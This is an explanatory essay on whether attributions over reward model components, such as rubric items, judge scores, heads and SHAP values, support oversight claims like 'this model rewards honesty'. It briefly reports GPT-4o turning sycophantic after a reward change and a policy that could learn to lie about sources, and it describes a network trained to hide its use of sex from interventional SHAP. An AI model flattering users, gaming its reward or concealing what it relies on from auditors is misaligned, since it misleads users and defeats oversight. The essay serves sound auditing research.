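# Can attribution over reward model components support trustworthy oversight claims?

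## What do people claim a reward model rewards, and what do those claims rest on?

A reward model is a computer model that scores answers. Developers train it to predict which answers people, or AI judges standing in for people, prefer. They then use its scores to train an AI system, such as a chatbot, to produce high-scoring answers more often. Most reward models are large neural networks that output a single number, and that number alone does not show why one answer scored higher than another.

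Many developers build the reward from named parts, such as a score for honesty and a score for conciseness, and calculate how much each part contributes. They use these figures to make claims such as "this reward model rewards honesty", and then use the claims as grounds for trusting, correcting or discarding a reward model. This practice is complicated because the parts tend to rise and fall together, and because quite different reward models can fit the same preferences about equally well.

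### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A person or an AI judge reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as the standard form of reward modelling. If the reward model gives the two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the judge picks answer 1 is

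P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to minimize the loss, which is the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all comparisons. Confident wrong predictions raise the loss most.

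Lambert points out that only differences in scores matter here. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions. Because both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the fit either.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most common ways to train an AI system with a finished reward model. In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. In rejection sampling, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and developers train it further on the ones that scored best. Both methods train the policy using the scores, without giving it access to the preferences behind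 them.

Small changes to the reward can affect how a released model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* attributes this to several changes that together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A year later the company traced its GPT-5 models' odd tendency to mention goblins and gremlins to a reward signal that favoured words for such creatures. It removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. In both cases, OpenAI learned what part of the reward was encouraging only after the models' behaviour had changed.

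### The parts of a reward

A component is a named input to the final reward score. Four kinds are common.

A rubric item is a written criterion against which a judge, nearly always a large language model (LLM), checks an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each item has a title, a weight and a description that opens with a category: essential, important, optional or pitfall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard way to combine the items. The judge returns 1 or 0 for each item, and a program multiplies each verdict by the item's weight, which is negative for a behaviour to avoid. The program then divides the sum by the total of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For example, if the positive weights total 10, an answer that satisfies items worth 5 and 3 and commits a fault worth −2 scores (5 + 3 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Rubric writers often set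 the weights by hand, and those weights record how much the writers intended each item to count. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the weights of 89 items from AI feedback, and these estimates can be wrong.

A judge score comes from an LLM instructed to rate answers for one broad quality, such as truthfulness, regardless of the prompt. For example, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) fed ten judges' scores into a small learned model that predicts an overall rating (*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*).

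Objective heads are part of the reward model itself. A head is a small final layer that turns the network's internal state into a number. Developers can attach several heads and train each to reproduce ratings on one objective, such as helpfulness or verbosity. Wang and colleagues' reward model has 19 heads and a further layer that combines their outputs in proportions that depend on the prompt.

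Sparse features also come from inside the network, but somebody has to label them after they are learned, whereas rubric items, judge scores and objective heads are labeled in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal state as a very long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given answer. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) placed one inside a reward model and made the reward a weighted sum of the features. GPT-4o then described each feature by reading texts that activated it. It described one as "ethical considerations" and another as calculations and programming.

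### Attributions

An attribution is any number that represents how much a component contributes to the reward, for one answer or over a dataset. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer whose high score came 40% from its helpfulness and 60% from its length, which would lead one to suspect the reward model of favouring long answers. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, each feature contributes its activation times its weight, and the contributions add up exactly to the reward.

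An attribution over a dataset summarizes many answers in one figure per component. This figure may be the component's weight, the average size of its contribution, or the accuracy lost when the component is missing. It can differ widely from the attribution for a single answer. For example, if a safety item is worth more than any other item and 99 in 100 answers satisfy it, it contributes the most to almost every individual score but rarely affects which of two answers scores higher.

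Equal weights also do not mean equal contributions. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) makes this point about rubrics with graded scores. A judge may score satisfied and unsatisfied answers at 0.9 and 0.1 on one item, and at 0.6 and 0.4 on another. It sorts the answers correctly on both items, but at equal weight the first moves the reward four times as much as the second.

An attribution computed over a dataset also depends on the audit data, meaning the answers in that dataset. Different audit data can give a different result even if the reward model is unchanged. If the audit data in the safety example had been answers to dangerous requests, far more of them would have failed the item, and the item's importance would have been higher.

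### Four things that "it rewards honesty" can mean

An oversight claim is a statement about what a reward model rewards, offered as a ground for trusting, correcting or rejecting it. The same few words can express claims about quite different things:

- A claim about the model concerns what one fitted reward model computes: "When an answer's honesty score rises and its other scores stay the same, this model's reward rises."
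- A claim about the preferences concerns the people or judges who supplied the labels: "The people who compared these answers favour honest ones."
- A claim about all good models covers every reward model that fits the data about equally well: "Any model that predicts these comparisons this accurately gives honesty a positive weight."
- A claim about the trained policy concerns the AI system afterwards: "A chatbot trained against this reward will give more honest answers."

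Claims about the model are the easiest to check, since anyone with access to it can change an input and see the new score. But they provide little information about the people who labeled the data. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) explain why in *From Weights to Words*. The options in a choice differ in many ways at once, so the choice does not show which difference drove it. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably does so for the small classes, not because Brown comes first alphabetically. People infer this without noticing, but a Bradley–Terry model lacks the background knowledge to do so and treats both differences as plausible reasons.

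Sometimes the data could not have shown the claimed preference. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If the two answers in every comparison were equally honest, the labels would carry no information about how much the annotators valued honesty. Any weight a fitted model gave to honesty would then have come from something other than that preference.

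Inferring what a reward model rewards from how people vote is no safer. Movva and colleagues found that on LMArena, a site where the public votes between chatbot answers, refusing the user's request cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, with length held constant. That is good evidence of how people vote, but Movva and colleagues add in a footnote that such features may not cause people's choices, and that a model can learn them anyway. The votes alone would look much the same whether a reward model penalised refusals directly or penalised something that usually accompanies them, such as brevity or an apologetic tone.

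These claims also depend on whose preferences the ratings reflect. Sprejer and colleagues interpret the importance of their judges as showing what humans value most, but the ratings came from an LLM playing personas such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. The ratings are therefore evidence about the LLM, though the claim may also be true of people.

Claims about the trained policy have the least direct support from measurements. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) considers together what reward models learn and what behaviours they teach. The method trains an LLM to write rubrics that make a judge agree with an opaque reward model as often as possible. For a reward model trained on the choices of ordinary users, the resulting rubrics favoured concrete deliverables even when they contained minor inaccuracies, and the researchers warn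 that training on such a reward could amplify made-up facts. The judge agreed with the reward model on about 76% of unseen comparisons, so even the claim about the reward model rests on an imperfect stand-in. As for the policy, Sodhi and colleagues say it remains unclear whether editing the rubric would produce better-behaved systems.

One reason to doubt these claims is that components can compensate for one another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that under a weighted sum, an answer that fails a critical criterion can win back the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. A policy may become less honest even though its reward model gives honesty a positive weight, because adding detail or confidence was an easier way to raise the reward.

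Whether a finding extends to all good models is a separate question. Studying one fitted model, however carefully, cannot answer it, because the question concerns other models that training could have produced. The range of good alternatives depends largely on how strongly the components are correlated.

### Why quality scores rise together

The correlation between two scores measures how closely they rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

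Scores for different qualities are often very highly correlated. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of human ratings, correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.943, while verbosity and helpfulness correlate at only 0.06. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four LLM judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so scores for qualities that sound quite distinct were almost interchangeable.

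Part of this is real, because a more capable writer tends to be more accurate, complete and clear in the same answer. Criteria can also depend on each other by their content. For example, an answer can hardly explain why a dose is safe if it has the dose wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) observes that the usual weighted sum ignores such dependencies.

Another part comes from the rater, because a good overall impression raises every individual mark. Psychologists have known about this halo effect since the 1920s. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason. This precaution may have limited effect. When Feuer and colleagues scored criteria separately, the raw scores changed a good deal but the ranking of the tested models did not.

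A good rater's scores for different traits can also be highly correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined LLMs that marked student essays on several traits. The raw correlations between traits ran from 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because students who are good at one aspect of writing are also good at others. After a statistical model removed what the essays themselves explained, the average correlation was 0.26. On two sets of essays that humans and LLMs marked for the same traits, the typical LLM showed less halo than either human rater. So better judges would reduce the overlap between components, but much of it would remain because it comes from the answers themselves.

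For reward models fitted to comparisons, the relevant correlation is between score differences rather than between scores across all answers, because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose 80% of the variance in both truthfulness and honesty scores comes from a shared prompt effect, because easy questions get high marks on both, and the remaining 20% varies from answer to answer, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two qualities. Across all answers, the correlation is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Between answers to the same prompt, the shared part cancels, and the correlation of the differences is only 0.5. The correlation of the differences can also be the higher of the two, if answers to the same prompt differ mainly in overall quality.

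Wojtowicz and colleagues work with difference vectors throughout, but their summary measures use pairs of options drawn independently from a whole collection. The covariance of the differences is then twice the covariance of the options, so the correlation is the same for both. This may not hold when the paired options share a prompt, so an auditor has to compute the correlation on the differences themselves.

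### The example reward model

We can work through these problems numerically with a toy reward model that has three inputs. Truthfulness (T) measures whether the claims in an answer are correct. Honesty (H) measures whether the answer fairly represents what its author knows and how sure the author is. The third input is conciseness (C). Each score has mean 0 and variance 1. T and H have a correlation of 0.9, and C is independent of both. The example ignores prompts, so score differences between answers have the same correlations.

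The target is an overall rating,

Y = 0.5T + 0.5H + 0.5C + noise,

where the noise is independent of the scores and has variance 1. The raters, in other words, care equally about all three qualities and are somewhat erratic. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example fits the reward to these ratings by least squares, which minimises the average squared error, instead of fitting it to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

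Now take two candidate reward models:

| | Weight on T | Weight on H | Weight on C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Model B has the same weights as the target, so its only error is the noise, and its loss is 1.00. Model A has zero weight on honesty and twice the target's weight on truthfulness, so its error is the noise plus 0.5H − 0.5T. The variance of H − T is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the extra loss is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, for a total of 1.05.

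The scores of A and B correlate at 0.98. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the two models put about 94 of every 100 random pairs of answers in the same order. In a test on 100 fresh answers, the gap in loss would be barely larger than its standard error, and it would take about 330 answers for the gap to reach two standard errors. Real datasets are often large enough to detect the difference, but a developer who treats losses within five per cent of the best as equally good would still accept either model. The gap shrinks as the correlation ρ between T and H rises. A's loss is 1 + 0.5(1 − ρ), which is 1.03 at the 0.943 found in *HelpSteer2* and 1.005 at 0.99.

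Yet "this model rewards honesty" is true of B and false of A, at least when the other scores stay fixed. Suppose an answer of average conciseness is correct throughout about its subject but falsely claims that sources were checked. If it lies one standard deviation above the mean on truthfulness and one below on honesty, model A gives it a score of 1 and model B a score of 0. The ratings used for fitting would almost never include such an answer, because the gap between its T and H is about four and a half times the standard deviation of T − H.

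## Why do SHAP values disagree when a reward model's inputs are correlated?

Models A and B fit the ratings about equally well, but their weights show that only model B uses the honesty score. Some developers instead combine components with a neural network or a set of decision trees, which have no single weight per component. To explain such a model, auditors often compute SHAP values, which divide one answer's score among the inputs. To compute them, the auditor must decide what the model would output if some of the inputs were unknown. When inputs are correlated, the two common ways of doing this can give opposite answers about whether a model rewards honesty.

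### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its rule for dividing credit from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on cooperative games. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, one has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the first cannot pass anything alone, the second always completes a majority, and the last adds nothing. Each party is equally likely to come second, so each gets a third of the credit, even the one with two seats.

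In general, let N be the set of n players, and let v(S) be the payoff that a group S of them can obtain without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what player i adds to the group. The first is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, it equals 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if S contains one of them.

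To explain a reward, the auditor treats the components as the players. Then v(N) is the answer's reward, and v(∅), the payoff with no inputs known, is the average reward over the audit data. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between this answer's reward and the average reward.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
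- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Some reward models report several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that these properties then require a separate set of Shapley values for each score.

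### Two ways to fill in missing inputs

A reward model cannot run on half its inputs, so v(S) needs a definition. The usual approach is to fill in the missing inputs with values from the audit data, many times over, and average the resulting rewards. The two versions of SHAP differ in which values they use:

- Interventional SHAP fills in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
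- Conditional SHAP fills them in with what the known inputs make likely: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here f is the reward model, x_S stands for this answer's known inputs, and X_rest for the missing inputs of a randomly drawn answer.

Suppose an answer is one standard deviation above the mean on truthfulness and honesty and average on conciseness (T = 1, H = 1, C = 0). If only its truthfulness is known, interventional SHAP fills in honesty scores that average 0, the mean of all answers. Conditional SHAP fills in honesty scores that average 0.9, the mean for answers with a truthfulness of 1 when the inputs follow a normal distribution.

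For a weighted sum, an input's interventional SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the mean. Truthfulness and honesty therefore get values of 1 and 0 under model A, and 0.5 each under model B.

In conditional SHAP, model A's payoff is 0 when no inputs are known, 0.9 when only honesty is known, and 1 when truthfulness is known, with or without honesty. The 0.9 is the expected truthfulness of an answer with an honesty of 1. Conciseness is average and unrelated to the other two inputs, so it contributes nothing. Truthfulness adds 1 if it comes before honesty and 0.1 if it comes after, which averages to 0.55. Honesty adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.45. Under model B, truthfulness and honesty each add 0.95 if they come first and 0.05 if they come second, so each gets 0.5.

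The table also includes the previous section's answer that falsely claims sources were checked (T = 1, H = −1, C = 0).

| | Honest answer: T | Honest answer: H | Dishonest answer: T | Dishonest answer: H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, interventional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B, interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model A, conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| Model B, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

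On the honest answer, interventional SHAP correctly gives the honesty score a value of 0 under model A, which does not use it. But that value would be 0.5 if the developer had happened to train model B instead. Conditional SHAP hardly changes between the two models, but it gives honesty almost half the credit under A, where honesty has zero weight. Over all answers, the root-mean-square difference between honesty's values under A and B is 0.5 for interventional SHAP and 0.12 for conditional SHAP.

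The dishonest answer shows the danger of reading conditional SHAP values as claims about the model. Model A does not penalize the false statement, since removing it and raising H to 1 would leave the reward unchanged. Yet conditional SHAP gives honesty −0.45 under model A, which looks like a penalty. The conditional values also differ much more between the two models here, at −0.45 and −0.95, because the models actually disagree about this answer.

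### Which version is right?

The dispute began because SHAP's software did not match its definition. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with conditional expectations. These are hard to estimate, so their software assumed that inputs were independent and computed the interventional version as an approximation.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated the approximation as a flaw and developed better estimates of the conditional version. In one test, they fitted a linear model to three equally correlated inputs and raised the correlation from 0 to 0.98. The standard software did worse than all of their methods once the correlation passed 0.05.

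In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the SHAP software had been right and the theory behind it wrong. They reasoned that the numbers fed into a model cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding things in the world. To find out what one number does, the auditor should therefore set it by hand and leave the others as they were, which breaks the correlation between them. They give the example of a model that returns its first input, where a second input always has the same value as the first. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between the two, although the model never uses the second. This violates the dummy property as most people would understand it, which is that an unused input gets no credit. Shapley's theorem still holds, though, because the property is formally about the payoffs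 v(S), and the second input does change those under conditional SHAP.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, and the interventional version came closer to their benchmark. They repeatedly drew four measurements from a smartphone dataset, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared both versions with each input's weight times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, that product is the interventional value itself. Aas and colleagues had likewise measured error against the quantity they preferred, the exact conditional values. Each experiment shows how well software computes its chosen quantity, so neither can settle which quantity an auditor should want.

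Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make a stronger case against the interventional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The interventional version splices together inputs from different answers, and many of the combinations hardly ever occur. In the example, about 5% of real answers with a truthfulness of 1 have an honesty score more than two standard deviations from what is usual for such answers, compared with 55% of the spliced inputs. These unusual inputs do no harm when the model is a weighted sum, because the weights are the same everywhere. But a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike any in its training data, and the SHAP values then partly reflect that behaviour.

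Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with 20 inputs. An outlier was a case whose first five inputs contradicted the other fifteen. The detector they trained was perfectly accurate, but interventional SHAP failed to rank those five inputs highest for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds when it had more noise. Conditional SHAP made this mistake far less often.

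They also showed that a developer can exploit interventional SHAP to hide what a model depends on. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for using sex. The new network made the same predictions in 98.5% of cases, but its interventional SHAP value for sex was zero. Presumably it had learned to infer sex from the remaining inputs. Conditional SHAP values were similar for both networks, as they must be when two models agree on the data.

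Frye and colleagues consider the zero falsely reassuring, since both networks treat people in the data almost identically. Models A and B are a similar pair, but the difference matters more for reward models because training pushes a policy toward answers that score well, whether or not they resemble the audit data. If the policy learns to answer correctly while lying about its sources, model A won't penalize the lies. An auditor could see this risk from honesty's interventional value of zero, but not from its conditional value of 0.45.

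Frye and colleagues prove that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional SHAP values come to depend only on how well each set of inputs predicts the label. They confirmed this on a survey of drug use by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten inputs. But even for the best possible predictor, these values don't show why raters preferred an answer, because an input can predict a preference without being a reason for it. If the raters had cared only about truthfulness and conciseness, weighted as in model A, honesty would still get 0.45 on the honest answer because it predicts truthfulness so well.

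Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. As an example where the model itself matters, they trained a model to predict loan defaults. They then simulated applicants resetting their inputs to the average, one at a time, in order of SHAP value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the applicants followed the interventional ranking.

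For a case where the goal is to learn about the world, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real measurements of gene activity. They first fitted it with the lasso, which tends to keep one input from a correlated group and set the rest to zero. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did, because it gave some credit to genes the lasso had dropped. When they instead used the elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated inputs, the interventional ranking found more genes than it had with the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. In the example, model A resembles a lasso solution and model B an elastic net solution, so whether honesty gets any interventional credit may depend on a setting that the developer chose for other reasons.

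The loan experiment favours the interventional version partly by design, since it changes one input and holds the rest fixed. Real applicants who pay off a debt usually change several inputs at once. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects more broadly that being "true to the model" takes the model out of the setting where people use it, which makes its effect on real populations harder to judge.

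*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which counts the effect that changing one input has on the others and separates it from the direct effect on the output. To use it, the auditor has to know why the inputs are correlated. If truthfulness and honesty rise together only because capable writers do well on both, changing one score doesn't change the other, so the causal values equal the interventional ones. The two sets of values differ if getting the facts right makes an answer more honest.

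Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that having two defensible versions of Shapley values is an irreconcilable problem for the whole approach. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful in its proper context. That reply works if the auditor has specified which kind of claim they are making, but "this model rewards honesty" leaves that unclear.

Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier pointed out that the dummy property fails, and they raised another objection that applies even to independent inputs. Suppose a reward is the sum of two equally weighted rubric items, and an answer satisfies both. If 99% of answers satisfy the first item and 50% satisfy the second, the first gets 1% of its weight in credit and the second gets 50%. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a breach of symmetry, because the model treats the two items identically. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable,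 because a common feature does little to explain why an answer's score differs from the average. Both descriptions are accurate. In practice, the heavily weighted safety item from the previous section would have a SHAP value close to zero on almost every answer.

Auditors can avoid part of the dispute by grouping correlated inputs, as Aas and colleagues suggest. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that if the inputs include one correlated group, attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions, while attributions to groups can succeed. In the example, both versions of SHAP give truthfulness and honesty a combined 1 on the honest answer under both models. On the dishonest answer, both versions give the pair 1 under model A and 0 under model B. But after grouping, the auditor can no longer say anything about honesty on its own.

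Grouping inputs also reduces the computation required. An exact calculation needs a payoff for every subset of inputs, and the 89 rubric items that Gaebler and colleagues weighted have about 6 × 10²⁶ subsets. For a weighted sum, the short formula lets interventional SHAP avoid this calculation. Otherwise auditors have to sample, and for conditional SHAP they also have to estimate how the inputs depend on one another. Chen and colleagues found that the sampled conditional values converge more slowly as the correlation rises.

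### The impossibility theorem

A component can have a positive SHAP value even when more of it would lower the reward, though auditors often assume otherwise. This can happen even for a single input. Suppose a reward model's conciseness term were C − 0.75C², so that the reward falls once answers become too short. An answer with C = 1 gets 0.25 from this term, and the average over all answers is −0.75, so conciseness has a SHAP value of 0.25 − (−0.75) = +1 in both versions. But a slightly more concise answer, with C = 1.2, would get 0.12 from the term.

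Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are unavoidable under three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means the same as efficient. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the data used for the average include values outside the range that the auditor is asking about.
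- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now take two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the answer, for example that the reward rises with the component and that it falls. The auditor uses some rule to choose between them on the basis of the attributions alone. Let the rule's specificity be the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity the probability that it accepts the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

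specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 on both sides, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof relies on SHAP's comparison of the reward with its average. However the reward behaves near the answer, changing it for inputs far from the answer can shift the average, and therefore the attribution, to any value. Two models can therefore have identical SHAP values even if the reward rises near the answer in one and falls in the other.

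The theorem rules out a guarantee for neural networks and similar models when the auditor has only the attributions. It does not cover several kinds of reward model. For a weighted sum, interventional SHAP recovers the direction of every effect. The theorem also does not cover yes/no rubric items, because they do not vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the result does extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, which would include many graded scores. Their proof applies to interventional SHAP. They expect a similar result for the conditional version but do not prove it.

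The theorem also concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was about as accurate as random guessing in almost every case. Five of the datasets were tabular, like component scores, and on those, measuring the slope of the output at the example sometimes worked much better.

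They recommend testing the behaviour of interest directly by running the model on many altered inputs. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This takes little compute for a reward model built from components, because the auditor can alter the component scores and rerun only the final step that combines them.

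### SHAP applied to a reward model

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, apply SHAP to reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred. They gave ten language models four signals besides the text: the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, its toxicity, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. The best model's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen preferred answer scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, rose from 0.74 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance.

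The four signals are components in the sense used here, but Oprea and Bâra present SHAP values only for individual words, and for only one pair of answers. In that example, a user has said that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred answer suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead, while the rejected one expresses gladness that the user enjoys drinking. "Alcohol" has a SHAP value of +0.72 in the preferred answer and +0.14 in the rejected one. Oprea and Bâra also used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the reward model's outputs on slightly altered versions of the text, and got similar results. They conclude that the reward model responds to supportive framing and safety in context rather than to isolated keywords.

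They do not state which version of SHAP they used. Their formula averages the change in reward when an input joins a group, but it does not define the reward of an incomplete group. SHAP software for text often replaces missing words with a blank token. That would be a third version, which uses one fixed filler instead of values from the data. "Deep" and "breaths" have exactly the same value, as do "using" and "mindfulness", which suggests that the software scored each pair as a block and split the credit evenly.

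Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that the definition of an absent input is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley calculation, and ask researchers to report it. Without that definition, readers can't tell whether +0.72 describes how the reward model uses the word "alcohol" or partly reflects the words that tend to appear with it. Even with the definition, a single pair of answers would be weak evidence for a general claim.

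Oprea and Bâra also don't examine how correlation affects their SHAP values, though they plot length against similarity and find a weak positive relation. To rank the four signals, they added each one separately to the text-only model and recorded the AUC: 0.80 with toxicity, 0.79 with similarity, 0.77 with length and 0.76 with refusal. They stress that the signals work best in combination, since all four together reach 0.84. But the separate gains add up to 0.16, while the joint gain is only 0.10. Some of this shortfall may arise because AUC is harder to raise as it approaches 1. The rest would mean that the signals overlap, so the gain from each one depends on which of the others the model already has.

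## How much does one input add once the others are known?

Oprea and Bâra measured how much each signal added to a model that had none of the others. An auditor can also start from the full model and measure how much accuracy it loses without one input. The result depends on what replaces that input and whether the auditor refits the model. For honesty under model B, these two choices reduce the measured accuracy loss from 0.5 to 0.0475.

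### Shuffling one input

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. To apply it to the honesty score of a reward model, an auditor takes four steps:

1. Compute the model's loss on answers with known ratings.
2. Shuffle the honesty scores, so that each answer keeps its own truthfulness, conciseness and rating but gets another answer's honesty score.
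3. Compute the loss again.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the increase in loss.

The method needs no retraining and works on any model. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that, for a weighted sum fitted by least squares, the expected increase is twice the squared weight times the input's variance. Under model B, each of the three inputs therefore gets 2 × 0.5² × 1 = 0.5. Model A is not the least-squares fit, so its values are calculated directly: 1.90 for truthfulness, 0 for honesty and 0.5 for conciseness.

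Shuffling combines inputs from different answers, just as interventional SHAP does. In the example, about a fifth of the shuffled answers have a gap between truthfulness and honesty so large that only 1 in 16,000 real answers would reach it. Hooker and Mentch compare this to a medical model with inputs for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

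In one simulation, the outcome was a known weighted sum of ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. When applied to random forests and small neural networks trained on 2,000 cases, the attribution method ranked this pair above three independent inputs with the same weight, and often above an input whose weight was 20% larger. It ranked the inputs correctly for linear models fitted to the same data. Correlated inputs and a flexible model are both needed to produce the misranking.

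A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on the first of two correlated inputs, and the forest learned this correctly wherever it had data. Where it had none, each tree predicted the average of some distant group of cases, and the second input could affect which group it used. Shuffling the second input moved cases into these empty regions and changed the predictions, so an irrelevant input looked important. Neural networks had a different problem. In the empty regions, 100 networks trained on such data made widely different predictions.

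As with interventional SHAP, this problem does not affect a plain weighted sum, but it may affect a learned combination of judge scores, like that of Sprejer and colleagues. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) calls unrestricted shuffling flawed and proposes replacements based on conditional shuffling and knockoffs, both described next.

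### Shuffling among similar answers

Shuffling an input breaks its links to both the outcome and the other inputs. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, note that either break can raise the loss, although usually only the break with the outcome is of interest. Their conditional permutation importance shuffles an input only among cases with similar values on the other inputs. For a reward model, that means exchanging honesty scores only between answers with similar truthfulness and conciseness scores. The result estimates how much the fitted model's accuracy depends on the part of the honesty score that the other scores do not predict.

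In the example, exact conditional shuffling gives truthfulness and honesty 0.095 each under model B, compared with 0.5 for conciseness. Under model A, truthfulness gets 0.19 and honesty still gets 0.

Exact shuffling requires knowing how the inputs depend on one another. Strobl and colleagues approximate it by using the cutpoints of each tree in the forest to divide the cases into cells, then shuffling within each cell. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) discusses an approach that works for any model. It predicts honesty from the other scores, shuffles the prediction errors among the answers, and adds them back to the predictions. This goes wrong if the prediction is poor, or if the errors are larger for some kinds of answer than for others.

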